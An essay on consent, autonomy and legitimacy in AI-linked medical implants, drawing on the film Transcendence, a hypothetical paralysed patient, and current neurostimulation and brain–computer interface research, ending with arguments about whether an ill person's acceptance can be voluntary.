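# Consent to AI-mediated healing and enhancement, and the oversight of the systems that provide it

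## The question and the concepts it rests on

In Wally Pfister's science fiction film *Transcendence* (2014), an artificial intelligence cures sick and injured people with microscopic machines that stay in their bodies. Nearly all of them come to it voluntarily. Once cured, they are far stronger and become part of a network that lets the AI speak and act through them at any time.

Whether their coming settles anything is a question about consent, the act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how informed consent replaced trust in the doctor's judgment as the core of medical ethics during the twentieth century. Informed consent works tolerably well for an operation with a definite end. It is less clear what a patient can permit by consenting to a treatment that leaves another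 agent connected to her for life. No system like the film's exists, but the same question arises for any linked system, meaning an AI system that treats or enhances people through devices or agents in their bodies and stays connected to them afterwards.

### The film and its critics

The AI in the film *Transcendence* is a copy of the AI researcher Will Caster. A member of a violent group called RIFT (Revolutionary Independence From Technology) shoots Caster with a polonium-laced bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn, also a researcher, uploads his mind into a computer, which she later connects to the internet. Two years later, the uploaded Caster has a laboratory in the desert. *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* (Prisco, 2014) describes sick people flocking there to be healed and to join his community.

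The film's first patient, a worker named Martin, did not ask to be treated. According to TV Tropes' *Transcendence*, a fan-written plot guide, two men beat him nearly to death, and Caster's machines repaired, strengthened and networked him all at once. Later patients volunteered. Caster claims that they keep their autonomy, but they work as a unit and he speaks through them, which the Patheos review, *Transcendence (dir. Wally Pfister, 2014)* (2014), takes as a sign that they are his servants. Government visitors discover that he can control them remotely and conclude that he is building an army.

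RIFT then captures Martin and cuts him off from the network. He begs his captors to let him go and dies of wounds that the connection would have healed. The group's leader announces that they have given him back his humanity. When a computer virus destroys Caster, the cured lose their powers, and Future Crunch's *Wally Pfister's Transcendence* (2014) observes that they react with surprise and loss rather than relief at being free.

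Critics who noticed the consent question answered it differently. *Transcendence, the Singularity and Anarchism* (2014) applies the libertarian non-aggression principle, which forbids starting the use of force against another person. By that rule, Caster does no wrong to the people he transforms after the first emergency, since they volunteered. But he wrongs everyone else by spreading copies of himself through the environment without letting them opt out, and he wrongs Evelyn by extracting data from her body without permission. The Patheos reviewer calls the followers "brainwashed" but grants in the same sentence that they joined voluntarily. He also wonders how anybody could tell coercion from cooperation when a person and a computer interface so seamlessly. This is hard to tell because the best evidence that people still govern themselves is ordinarily their own word, and a system that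 can speak through a person can also make that person say "I am still free".

Seth Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, approaches the story as a researcher on global catastrophic risk. He highlights an episode in which RIFT posts a video of a man whom Caster has made strong enough to lift an 800-pound object. RIFT hopes to provoke widespread condemnation, but the video attracts new volunteers instead.

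Baum thinks the most interesting question is whether the characters should have shut Caster down, given that this also shuts down the internet. He argues that civilization probably needs electronics to build a desirable AI and to settle space. It can last about a billion years on Earth without them, and many orders of magnitude longer with them. Caster was himself an AI heading towards space, and he seemed sentient and happy. He was making people healthier, stronger and at least as happy as before while cleaning up the environment, and more likely than not he would have kept doing good. Baum concludes that the shutdown was a mistake if the internet is gone for good, because it gives up an astronomically large future, but right if the loss is temporary, because it allows time to think about AI more carefully.

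Neither half of that verdict depends on whether the volunteers consented. If the film instead showed Caster's machines entering people's homes at night and treating them in their sleep, with the same results for health, strength and happiness, all seven of Baum's factors would be the same. Anyone who finds this second version worse believes that permission matters apart from benefit. The omission is understandable in a film review that weighs the fate of civilization, but a weighing of gains and losses can look complete even when it leaves out consent.

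### The test case

The film includes uploaded minds, terrorists and the end of the internet, which make careful argument harder. A smaller invented case keeps the relevant part without these distractions.

An injury has left a woman paralysed. The provider of a linked system offers her a free implant that will restore her movement, on three conditions: the link is permanent, the system updates the implant's software automatically, and the system may take control of her limbs in an emergency. She is an adult with a clear mind, nobody is pressuring her, and she says yes.

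Parts of this are close to existing medicine. Closed-loop devices are already in use. These are implants that sense a signal, interpret it by algorithm and act on the body without a user or doctor deciding each time. The test case adds a remote system with a standing power over what the body does. That power is the system's reach, meaning everything it can do to, through or with the people connected to it, whether or not it ever does so. The system has this reach from the first day, even if it doesn't move the woman's arm for ten years. It acts through her when it uses the link to produce or block her movements, speech or decisions.

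She is accepting healing, an intervention that restores the capacities health requires. If the implant also let her lift 800 pounds, that part would be enhancement, which raises capacities beyond what health requires. The border is blurry (a repaired leg that never tires seems to be both), but one reason it matters for consent is that refusal has different consequences. Refusing healing leaves a paralysed woman paralysed, but a healthy woman can refuse enhancement and remain healthy.

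The other difference appears in emergencies, when doctors treat unconscious patients on presumed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It could mean that the patient has silently agreed, which is a fiction. More plausibly, it means that she would have agreed had she been able to decide, since most people would and nothing suggests that she is an exception. Martin's wounds were closed in the same procedure that gave him superhuman strength and a permanent connection to Caster. Presumed consent covers closing the wounds but not the strength or the connection, because nobody can safely assume that most people would want those.

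### What consent does, and what it takes

People hold claims against one another. The woman in the test case has a claim against being cut into, and everyone else has a matching duty not to cut into her. When she consents to surgery, she waives that claim for a particular surgeon and a particular act. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich) says that competent adults can in this way permit acts that would otherwise be rights violations. The act need not change physically. In an example from *Contentment is not consent* (Wells 2026), a surgeon's incision is a battery before consent, and the same cut is lawful afterwards.

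*Advance research directives*, an article on consent to future research, treats consenting as a speech act that also changes the consenter's relations with third parties. On this view, once A has permitted B to do something, C has neither the obligation nor the right to stop it. So if a volunteer's consent to Caster's link was valid, RIFT cannot claim to be cutting the link on the volunteer's behalf.

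A waiver is also much weaker than a sale. The legal article *Election Defined* describes a waiver as temporary, with the holder keeping control of the right and free to withdraw consent. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* similarly describes each person as having a "perimeter of rights", with consent turning the protection off and on again for specific actions. The word "permanent" in the woman's agreement fits poorly with both descriptions.

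Consent is valid only if the person giving it is competent, understands what she is agreeing to and acts voluntarily. Competence is the ability to understand the matter in hand and decide about it. Voluntariness is freedom from controlling pressure, of which coercion is the clearest example. On the usual philosophical definition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coercing a patient means threatening her with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against either her present situation or the one she ought to be in. Millum and Bromwich insist that valid consent also requires understanding, though philosophers dispute how much is needed and whether a fair chance to understand would be enough. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* reproduces a more detailed scheme by the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, which has seven elements, the last two being a decision in favour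 of a plan and the authorization of it. These two are separate because a patient may decide that an implant is her best option without yet authorizing anyone to proceed.

These conditions apply more strictly in some cases than in others. A nurse drawing blood does not have to explain the procedure in detail to a confused patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the demand for robust consent tends to rise when an intervention carries more risk and impact, touches more on contested values, or involves a more private part of the body, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. The test case ranks high on all of these except possibly the last, since a linked system could have close supervision or none.

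### Four things that look like consent

Assent is agreement from someone who lacks the competence to authorize what is happening, such as a small child who agrees to an injection. Doctors are right to seek it, but permission has to come from elsewhere. Uptake is the number of people who accept an offer. The response to RIFT's video is uptake. It shows that people wanted what Caster was offering, but not whether any of them knew he would be able to talk through their mouths.

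Gratitude is harder to dismiss as a sign of consent, and a court has recently accepted something close to it. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that an adult without the mental capacity to decide about their care may still validly consent to confinement by expressing contentment with the arrangements. The court reasoned, humanely, that such people can have meaningful views about whether a place feels like home or like detention, and that those views should carry weight. The draft code before the court also required evidence of a positive attitude, not just a lack of protest. Wells replies that the court confused a mood with an act. He argues that feelings should count heavily in deciding what is good for someone, but that consent is a communicated decision about what others may do, and it has to be about the restrictions themselves. A resident may be content because they love the garden,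 without knowing that the door is locked.

Whoever is right about care homes, the comparison of the garden and the door applies to the test case with little change. The woman may be delighted to walk again, but because her delight is about walking, we can't tell from it whether she agreed to let the system hold her arm still.

Later approval fails as consent for a different reason. It comes after the act that needed permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses patients who refuse a treatment even though reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had it. Current medical practice still honours the refusal. The problem is worse with a linked system, because the system has altered the person who approves afterwards and may still be altering them.

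Martin's last scene helps to distinguish these concepts. He never agreed to join the network, yet he pleads to return to it. RIFT has already cut the connection by then, so the plea is presumably his own, and it is a very strong reason to let him go. Wells notes that objections have force even when the objector could not give valid consent, and Martin is objecting to what RIFT is doing to him. But his plea cannot retroactively give permission for Caster's original intervention.

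### Scope

Even valid consent permits only some acts, and those acts are its scope. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists what determines this scope among the main philosophical questions about consent. People consent to an act under a description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to be touched for any other purpose. A surgeon who secretly performs an experimental procedure on a patient anaesthetised for an operation has no permission for it, even if the patient's consent to the operation was valid.

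The phrase "emergency control of her limbs" surely covers steadying the woman's legs when she stumbles near a staircase. It probably also covers walking her to the exit during a fire while she is frozen with fear. It is unclear whether the system may then turn her around and use her arms to drag a stranger out, because the agreement doesn't say whose emergency counts. If her original consent also lets the system stop her hand as she reaches to sign a cancellation form, because it judges that disconnection would endanger her, then it permits almost anything.

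### Three questions inside one word

People who defend an arrangement like Caster's by pointing out that everyone joined voluntarily are usually answering three questions at once: whether a person was wronged, whether that person is still self-governing, and whether the system may hold this power.

Consent bears most directly on whether somebody was wronged, while autonomy means governing one's choices and life by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what makes values a person's own, but on any account, autonomy in a single choice differs from autonomy over a life. The woman's consent may be informed, unhurried and entirely her own, and the link may still make most of her decisions for the next thirty years. Or she may sign in a rush without reading anything, and the link may only ever do what she wants.

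The question about power concerns legitimacy, the right to exercise power over people, as distinct from the good or harm the power does. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Transcendence*, Caster's motives turn out to have been benign. Even if they were, that would not settle whether his power was legitimate. Medicine has long held that a doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would help. A system connected to thousands of people raises the further difficulty that each person can waive only her own claims. The same difficulty arises in arguments about whether governments rest on the consent of the governed.

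The answers can easily differ within a single case. Caster wrongs Evelyn by taking data from her body without asking, yet she remains outside his network and is self-governing enough to leave him. A volunteer who knowingly hands all her decisions to the system has stopped governing herself, but connecting her may not have wronged her, unless nobody can waive the right to self-government. A well-run public programme, with inspectors and a right of appeal, could be entitled to operate linked implants and still wrong a sedated patient if a nurse collected her signature.

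In the final case, a million people have the same implant as the woman. All of them validly consented to emergency control, and the system has never used it, so they still run their own lives. Nobody has been wronged. But the system can halt all of them at the same moment, including bus drivers whose passengers did not consent.

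## How existing devices act on and through people

No device in use today could halt a million people at once, but surgeons already implant devices that act on a patient's brain hundreds of times a day without asking her, and researchers have built others that carry out an action before the user is aware of attempting it. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and neural interfaces, describes the field as systems that read from the brain and write to it. The essay argues mainly for implants under clinical supervision and sets aside consumer gadgets and speculative enhancement. The evidence is similarly limited. Almost everyone who has lived with such an implant was seriously ill or paralysed beforehand and had a medical team watching, so their experience is a better guide to healing than to enhancement.

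### The closed loop, step by step

A closed-loop device senses a signal, reduces it to a few numbers, and classifies those numbers to determine whether to act. Somebody also adjusts the device's settings over weeks or months. The clearest example is responsive neurostimulation (RNS), an epilepsy treatment from the American company NeuroPace. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013.

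The RNS stimulator sits in the patient's skull. Two leads run from it to the places where her seizures start or spread. Each lead has four electrodes that can both record and deliver current. The recorded voltage changes constantly and contains too much detail to act on directly, so the device computes a feature, a number that summarises a short stretch of the signal. *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* lists three methods the RNS device uses: area, line length and half-wave. Area adds up the size of the signal over a window of time. Line length adds up the differences between successive samples, Σ|x(t) − x(t−1)|, so it rises when the signal becomes bigger or faster. The half-wave method detects single waves of a particular height and duration.

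Classification is then a matter of comparing numbers. With the area method, the device compares the most recent stretch of signal (A_short) with a longer stretch (A_long) and registers a detection whenever

A_short > (1 + θ) × A_long

where θ is a threshold that the doctor programs. If θ is 0.63, the recent signal has to be more than 63 per cent larger than usual. Nothing in the formula refers to what the patient is doing, what she wants, or even whether she is having a seizure. When the inequality holds, the device delivers current, most commonly in bursts of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

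People adjust the device's settings, which is slower than the device's own responses. According to *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control*, the device at first only records, so that the doctor can learn what the patient's seizures look like before programming any stimulation. *Sleep disruption is not observed with brain‐responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy* describes how clinicians then repeatedly tune the settings for each patient, using the recordings and the number of seizures she reports. The doctor therefore chooses the rule for stimulation, and the device applies it on its own. The patient's reports influence the rule, but she has no say in any particular stimulation.

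### Epilepsy and Parkinson's disease

*Cortical stimulation in pharmacoresistant focal epilepsies* puts the usual number of detections at 600 to 2,000 a day, which adds up to about six minutes of stimulation. Some patients have only tens a day. If each detection triggers stimulation, a patient in the usual range signs one consent form and then receives between about 220,000 and 730,000 separate interventions in her brain each year without approving each one. The number alone is not an objection, since pacemaker patients don't approve each paced beat either, and asking a patient before each burst would defeat the purpose of the treatment.

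The purpose of the bursts has changed, however. Each one was originally meant, roughly, to stop a seizure, as a patient would naturally assume. According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, doctors now generally set the device to respond to abnormal activity between seizures, so that it stimulates often and modifies the epileptic network over the long term. With these settings, the same hardware provides something closer to a continuous treatment, and a consent form that mentioned only stopping seizures as they began would no longer describe it very accurately.

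The treatment seems to work, although the reduction in seizures was smaller in the controlled trial than in later follow-up. In the main trial, 191 adults received the implant, and for twelve weeks the researchers switched stimulation on in about half of them, without telling patients or assessors which half. Seizures fell by 37.9 per cent with stimulation and 17.3 per cent without. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* adds that the two groups did not differ in their proportion of responders, which usually means patients whose seizures fall by at least half. Once everybody had stimulation, the reduction grew to 53 per cent at two years, and the median reduction after nine years was 75 per cent. There was no comparison group by then, so new drugs, or disappointed patients leaving the study, could explain part of the growth.

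Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease usually sends a constant train of electrical pulses through electrodes to the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement, whether or not the patient needs them at that moment. In many patients, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second grows stronger in this structure when medication wears off and the body becomes slow and stiff. Adaptive DBS measures this rhythm and uses it to raise or lower the current within limits that a clinician has set.

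The FDA approved an adaptive system from Medtronic in 2025. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a blinded trial in which each patient received both. The trial used a faster rhythm as its signal and found better movement and quality of life with adaptive stimulation. It included only four patients, all men, so it is better evidence of feasibility than of how much a typical patient would gain. Both versions of the device change how easily a person can move from one minute to the next, but they don't determine which movements she makes.

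### Stimulating at signs of craving

Few people identify with their seizures or stiffness, but a craving is closer to a motive, so a device that responds to one comes closer to intervening in what a person does. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first two participants in a trial of such a device. The Stanford team used the NeuroPace epilepsy stimulator but placed its electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that becomes active when people anticipate a reward. Both participants were women, aged 45 and 56, with severe obesity and binge eating disorder. Each had lost weight after gastric bypass surgery and then regained it. The trial was planned for six participants, according to *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*.

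For the first six months, the device only recorded. The women swiped a magnet over it whenever they had a craving and were about to eat, swiped again at relaxed moments for comparison, and kept a diary. In the laboratory, a psychiatrist used a mood provocation, then the team presented a 5,000-kilocalorie buffet of each woman's favourite foods and watched through a one-way mirror. Slow activity in the nucleus accumbens (two to eight cycles per second) rose in the two seconds before a bite during loss-of-control eating, but not before bites of an ordinary meal.

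The team then programmed the area detector to detect this signal. Every two seconds, the device compared the latest reading with the average for the past two minutes. If the reading exceeded the average by a set margin (between 63 and 100 per cent) on both sides of the brain at once, the device stimulated for ten seconds.

After six months of this, episodes of lost control had fallen by 80 per cent in one woman and 87 per cent in the other, who no longer met the criteria for the disorder. They lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms without any instructions about diet. Neither had a serious adverse event. These changes are large, but they justify little beyond a larger trial, because only two people took part, and they mostly reported the changes themselves, knew during the main phase that stimulation was on, and may have changed their habits for other reasons.

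The device stimulated about 400 times a day for ten seconds each, or more than an hour in total. The researchers capped it at 700 stimulations a day and allowed it to work only between seven in the morning and ten at night, because sleep produces rhythms similar to those that trigger it. Yet when they enrolled, the women were reporting lost control only a few times a week. The device must therefore have stimulated hundreds of times at other moments for every episode it could have prevented, and Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that their signal was not always specific to craving. It is unclear how the other stimulations affected experiences such as looking forward to an evening with friends.

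Both women said they had more control over their eating, which was why they had agreed to the treatment. Their reports count strongly in its favour. But part of that control now depended on a device, and they could neither make nor refuse its individual decisions.

### Decoders that complete what the user starts

Brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) mostly read brain activity. Electrodes record the firing of neurons while a paralysed person imagines moving, and a decoder translates the firing into a command for a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. In a very simple decoder, the cursor's velocity v is a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates r, or v = Wr. The software finds the weights W during calibration, when the user tries to follow targets on a screen and each pattern of firing can be matched to roughly what she intended. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten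 People’s Privacy?*, first published in November 2025, reports that roughly 90 people had received such implants over two decades.

A simple decoder responds to the user's attempt to move, while more ambitious systems are designed to anticipate it. Nancy Smith enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. She joined a clinical trial under Richard Andersen, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, and received an extra implant in the posterior parietal cortex, which contributes to planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the system played the notes, producing simple melodies such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

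Smith said that playing the piano felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". According to Andersen, this was because the system had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

The piano played what Smith meant it to play, so the machine was not overriding her, but she lacked the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who is doing something. That feeling depends partly on timing, since people expect an effect to follow their effort, and here the effect came first. She may also have lost the chance to hold back. A person about to strike a key can usually still stop, but a decoder that acts on the plan leaves less time to do so. Scientific American's account leaves open whether Smith could have withheld a note once the system had detected her plan to play it.

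Effortless control doesn't always feel alien. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* quotes P9, a participant in the trials run by Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. P9 liked a new cursor decoder because it felt effortless and "just glided where I wanted it to go". Smith and P9 both describe something happening by itself, but P9 still recognises the movement as the one he or she wanted.

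Neuralink has also tested a "teleporting" cursor. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, explains that the software tries to recognise which object the user is aiming for and puts the cursor there at once. The user can therefore correct a mistake only after the cursor has arrived, rather than steering it back when it drifts towards the wrong button, as she could with an ordinary cursor.

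Synchron, a rival company in New York, is considering whether to automate the correction too. In unpublished work, its researchers can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option, and so slightly before she knows she is making a mistake. Tom Oxley, the company's chief executive, says automatic correction would be faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf.

Speech leaves even more for the software to fill in. A common design estimates from the neural signal how likely each speech sound is, and then uses a language model to find a plausible sentence. In simplified form, it chooses the sentence S with the highest value of

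log P(signal | S) + λ log P(S)

The first term measures how well a sentence fits the recording, and the second measures how likely that sentence is in ordinary language. When λ is zero, the output depends only on the brain signal and contains more errors, while a very large λ makes the output fluent but almost independent of the person. Matt Angle, chief executive of the BCI company Paradromics, describes AI as adding a "dial" that trades agency against speed. The weight λ is one form of that dial, but engineers normally set it, and a user may not know it exists.

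When the signal is good, completion can be very faithful. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used a speech implant independently every day for two years, with 99 per cent accuracy, and was able to work full time. This is a single case, but a long test in ordinary life.

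Signals recorded from outside the skull are weaker. Meta trained its Brain2Qwerty v2 system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who typed for ten hours each while wearing a device that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The company fine-tuned large language models on the neural data so that the system could use the meaning of a sentence to help identify its words. The weaker the signal, the more a system must rely on what people usually say, which is a drawback for anyone with something unusual to say, such as a patient who wants to refuse a treatment that everybody expects her to welcome.

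One Neuralink volunteer who can't speak uses his implant with Grok, a chatbot that suggests and drafts replies, which lets him converse at a typical speed. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, suspects that a chatbot mediating all of a person's conversations would have an outsized influence on what he says, and eventually on who he is.

Oxley goes further and predicts that BCIs will infer wants that users aren't conscious of and perhaps nudge their behaviour. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is sceptical, because what a BCI can decode depends on training data that is hard to obtain. Current results fit her caution. Andersen's group has decoded inner speech from a tiny vocabulary in two participants, and has found neurons that become active when a blackjack player decides whether to take another card. But Farahany's worry applies even if BCIs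 can't infer unconscious wants, as long as accepting a draft is easier than composing a reply.

### Whether users still feel like themselves

Smith's remarks describe one person's experience. Interview studies of DBS patients include somewhat more people, although they mostly concern continuous stimulation. Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, followed 29 patients from before surgery until 18 to 24 months afterwards. The patients' movement improved but their social adjustment did not, and some said they no longer recognised themselves.

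Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017), in *I Miss Being Me*, interviewed 17 people treated with DBS for Parkinson's disease. Some felt that the treatment had restored them, others that they had deteriorated. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people treated with DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The title of their study, *Becoming more oneself?*, suggests that change does not have to feel like loss. A patient who has spent years obeying compulsions may see who they are after treatment as their real self.

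In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants only warned them when a seizure was likely. The devices gave some of them more confidence and control, but could also cause distress and a feeling of lost control. The implants did not stimulate the brain, so advice alone can apparently alter how people see themselves.

The main criticism of this literature is that ethicists have concluded too much from it. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers that mentioned changes to personality, identity or autonomy, but very few primary studies to support them. They object that a small number of striking interviews has made the changes look common. They are unlikely to be doubting patients' accounts,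 since Frederic Gilbert is also the first author of two interview studies in this literature.

Causes are also hard to identify from the interviews. Parkinson's disease can itself change personality, doctors often reduce medication after surgery, and someone who recovers in a few weeks from fifteen years of illness may feel strange because of the recovery itself. The reports are therefore good evidence that such changes happen to some people but poor evidence of how often the current causes them, so a doctor could not honestly give the woman in the test case a percentage.

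### What the network carries today

The loop of an RNS implant runs inside the patient's head and needs no outside connection. Patients use a home monitor to upload brain recordings to a cloud database, where the doctor reviews them later. The doctor changes the stimulation settings with a separate programming device. Some other systems allow changes from a distance, and since 2021 an Abbott service has let clinicians in the United States reprogram certain implanted stimulators during a remote session. Software can also add functions after surgery. For example, doctors can switch on adaptive stimulation in compatible Medtronic devices that patients already have. In these cases, a clinician makes the change and the patient takes part. The test case's updates are automatic, so neither the clinician nor the patient is involved in making them.

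Decoders could connect patients more closely by learning from all of them together. In a post of 2 October 2026, Neuralink listed pooling data across participants among its future directions. It also wrote that participants had used their implants for over 50,000 hours and that it had used the resulting data to pretrain "a foundation model for BCI" (reproduced in English in ETV Bharat, 2026, a Kannada-language report on the company's cursor-control record). News outlets made a stronger claim that month, reporting that Neuralink had trained a model on 50,000 hours of neural signals, which sounds like a single model of everybody's brain. But The News International describes components tailored to each participant from that person's recordings. The first participant alone supplied more than 9,000 hours.

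Encoders turn raw neural firing into a more stable signal for the decoder. They learn from recurring patterns in the recordings, so nobody has to label what the user intended at each moment. Because neural signals drift, participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week on calibration. For some, that fell to about ten minutes. In one experiment, a decoder was still usable about 20 months after its calibration. A participant also set a company record for cursor control of 11.32 bits per second, a measure that combines the speed and accuracy of selecting targets. All these figures come from Neuralink, and Łysoń warns against comparing the record with other laboratories' results because the tasks differ.

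The evidence on pooling data from several participants is mixed. According to Łysoń, pooled models have not yet improved live control. The News International describes one test in which Neuralink transferred a model from P9 to another participant, P2, with 99 per cent of its parameters fixed, and the model still outperformed P2's existing decoder. Both reports could be right if that test used stored recordings rather than live control.

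Pooling brain recordings from many subjects already improves decoding. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) presents a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved performance on eight decoding tasks. If the approach reaches patients, one person's recordings will affect how another person's implant decodes her brain activity, and a single update could change, on the same day, how implants turn many people's intentions into actions.

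Neuralink's trials have few participants so far. The company's latest count, from 25 November 2026, was "30+ participants", according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A year earlier, Scientific American had counted at least 13, with more than 10,000 people on the waiting lists. The new trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval, but Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) notes that the implant is still investigational and does not restore physical movement.

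### From reading to moving

Other devices do restore some movement. Stimulators that lift a weak foot at each step have been on the market for years, and many respond automatically to a sensor. The device closest to the implant in the test case is experimental. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez and colleagues, 2023) describes a man with electrodes over his motor cortex and on his spinal cord. A decoder converted his intention to take each step into stimulation of the nerves that drive the legs, and he could stand, walk and climb stairs.

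The command can also come from another person. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with six people and no implants. One player in a video game imagined moving a hand to fire a cannon. A computer picked up the signal from the player's scalp and sent it over the internet to a magnetic coil above a second person's head, which made that person's hand press a touchpad. The first person literally acted through the second, with the second person's agreement and for the length of a game.

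The table sorts the kinds of reach by stage of development. "Exists" means doctors use it in ordinary care, "experimental" means researchers have shown it in people, and "imagined" means nobody has shown it in people.

| Reach | Exists | Experimental | Imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Brain recordings that RNS patients upload for their doctors | Decoding of cursor movements, speech and some simple choices | Reading any thought at will |
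| Advise | Routine advice from a doctor who has reviewed the recordings | Implants that warn of seizures; chatbot replies for a BCI user | Constant guidance from wishes the user isn't aware of |
| Stimulate | RNS for epilepsy; adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease | Stimulation at signs of craving | A remote AI that adjusts a person's motives without a clinician |
| Block | Interruption of seizure activity | Reduction of loss-of-control eating | Stopping a hand as it reaches for a cancellation form |
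| Move | Stimulators that lift a weak foot during walking | Walking by brain–spine interface; a hand movement on another person's signal | Emergency control of the limbs by a remote AI |
| Coordinate several people | None | A link between two people in a video game | Caster's network; halting a million implant users at once |

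## Whether an ill person can freely accept the offer

The woman in the test case is paralysed when she receives the offer. Some people argue that nobody in her position can really refuse it, so her acceptance isn't valid consent.

### The no-alternatives argument

Laid out in steps, the worry is this:

1. The woman has no acceptable alternative to the linked implant.
2. A choice made without an acceptable alternative is not voluntary.
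3. Consent that is not voluntary is void.
4. So her consent to the implant is void.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument would also invalidate consent to life-saving surgery. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, consider a person with a cancer that will kill her unless a surgeon removes it. She too may feel that she has no acceptable alternative. If steps 2 and 3 were both true, her consent would be void and the operation would be a battery, so surgeons could operate only on people who had an acceptable alternative to surgery. Hardly anyone believes this, so at least one of the two steps must be false.

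One could try to rescue the argument by separating misfortune from injustice. The cancer patient lacks options because of her disease, whereas a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial lacks them because his society is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, after which American military doctors amputated limbs to save the lives of consenting patients. They were right to do so whether the injuries came from the earthquake alone or partly from builders who had ignored safety rules, even if American meddling in Haitian politics had helped the builders get away with it. How someone became desperate may determine who owes her compensation, but it doesn't make it wrong to treat her.

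Step 1 is also open to doubt. Paralysis need not be fatal, and whether life with it is acceptable depends a great deal on a person's other circumstances. A woman with reliable carers, an accessible flat and a job she likes has a real alternative to the implant. She has no such alternative if refusing it means spending her days in bed because nobody will pay for a carer. In that case, a better care budget would make her choice freer without any change to the offer.

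The cancer operation differs from the test case, however, because the surgeon has to cut to reach the tumour, while nothing about a spinal injury requires the patient to accept automatic software updates for life. The provider chose that condition. The cancer example shows that desperation alone doesn't void consent, but it doesn't show that a provider may set whatever terms it likes for desperate people.

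### Two accounts of a voluntary choice

Bioethicists usually treat voluntariness as the absence of control, as Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp did in defending this approach in the 1980s. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, explain that control can come from other people, through coercion or manipulation, or from within, through a loss of self-control typical of mental illness. The woman's paralysis limits what she can do but doesn't control her decision, so on this account her consent is voluntary unless the provider has coerced or manipulated her.

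Henden and Bærøe prefer an account from the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. On her view, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. An objective standard of well-being determines which alternatives are acceptable. A man who marries the only person who would have him therefore still chooses voluntarily if he marries for love.

Henden and Bærøe's own example is trials that give heroin to addicts for whom other treatments have failed. An addict may find life on the street unbearable and believe that she could never abstain, so the trial seems her only option. Her belief may be false, since depression and repeated failure can convince people that they can't do things they could. Henden and Bærøe admit that they have no evidence of how addicts actually decide. But doctors can still act on their point about beliefs. If the woman in the test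 case accepts the link only because nobody has told her about another trial or a rehabilitation programme, a doctor can tell her before she signs.

Olsaretti's definition concerns whole options, but it can also be applied to the parts of this one. The woman wants to walk, and would probably take the implant even if her life without it were tolerable. If the provider had also offered the same implant without the link, she would presumably have chosen that. So she accepts the movement because she wants it, and the link because she can't get the movement any other way. If life without the implant is unacceptable, only her acceptance of the movement is voluntary in Olsaretti's sense.

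Patients who have faced a comparable decision describe it both as voluntary and as their only choice. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* (Escritt, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 13 studies, mostly based on interviews, of 328 people who had joined early cancer trials. Phase 1 trials test whether a new drug is safe and how much of it people can take. They have traditionally offered little prospect of benefit, and many patients who join have run out of standard treatments. In five of the studies, one of low quality, patients felt their consent was voluntary and valued making the decision themselves. In two of those five, patients also said they had no choice, although they knew they could decline. One of them said, "I think it's the only choice I've got really."

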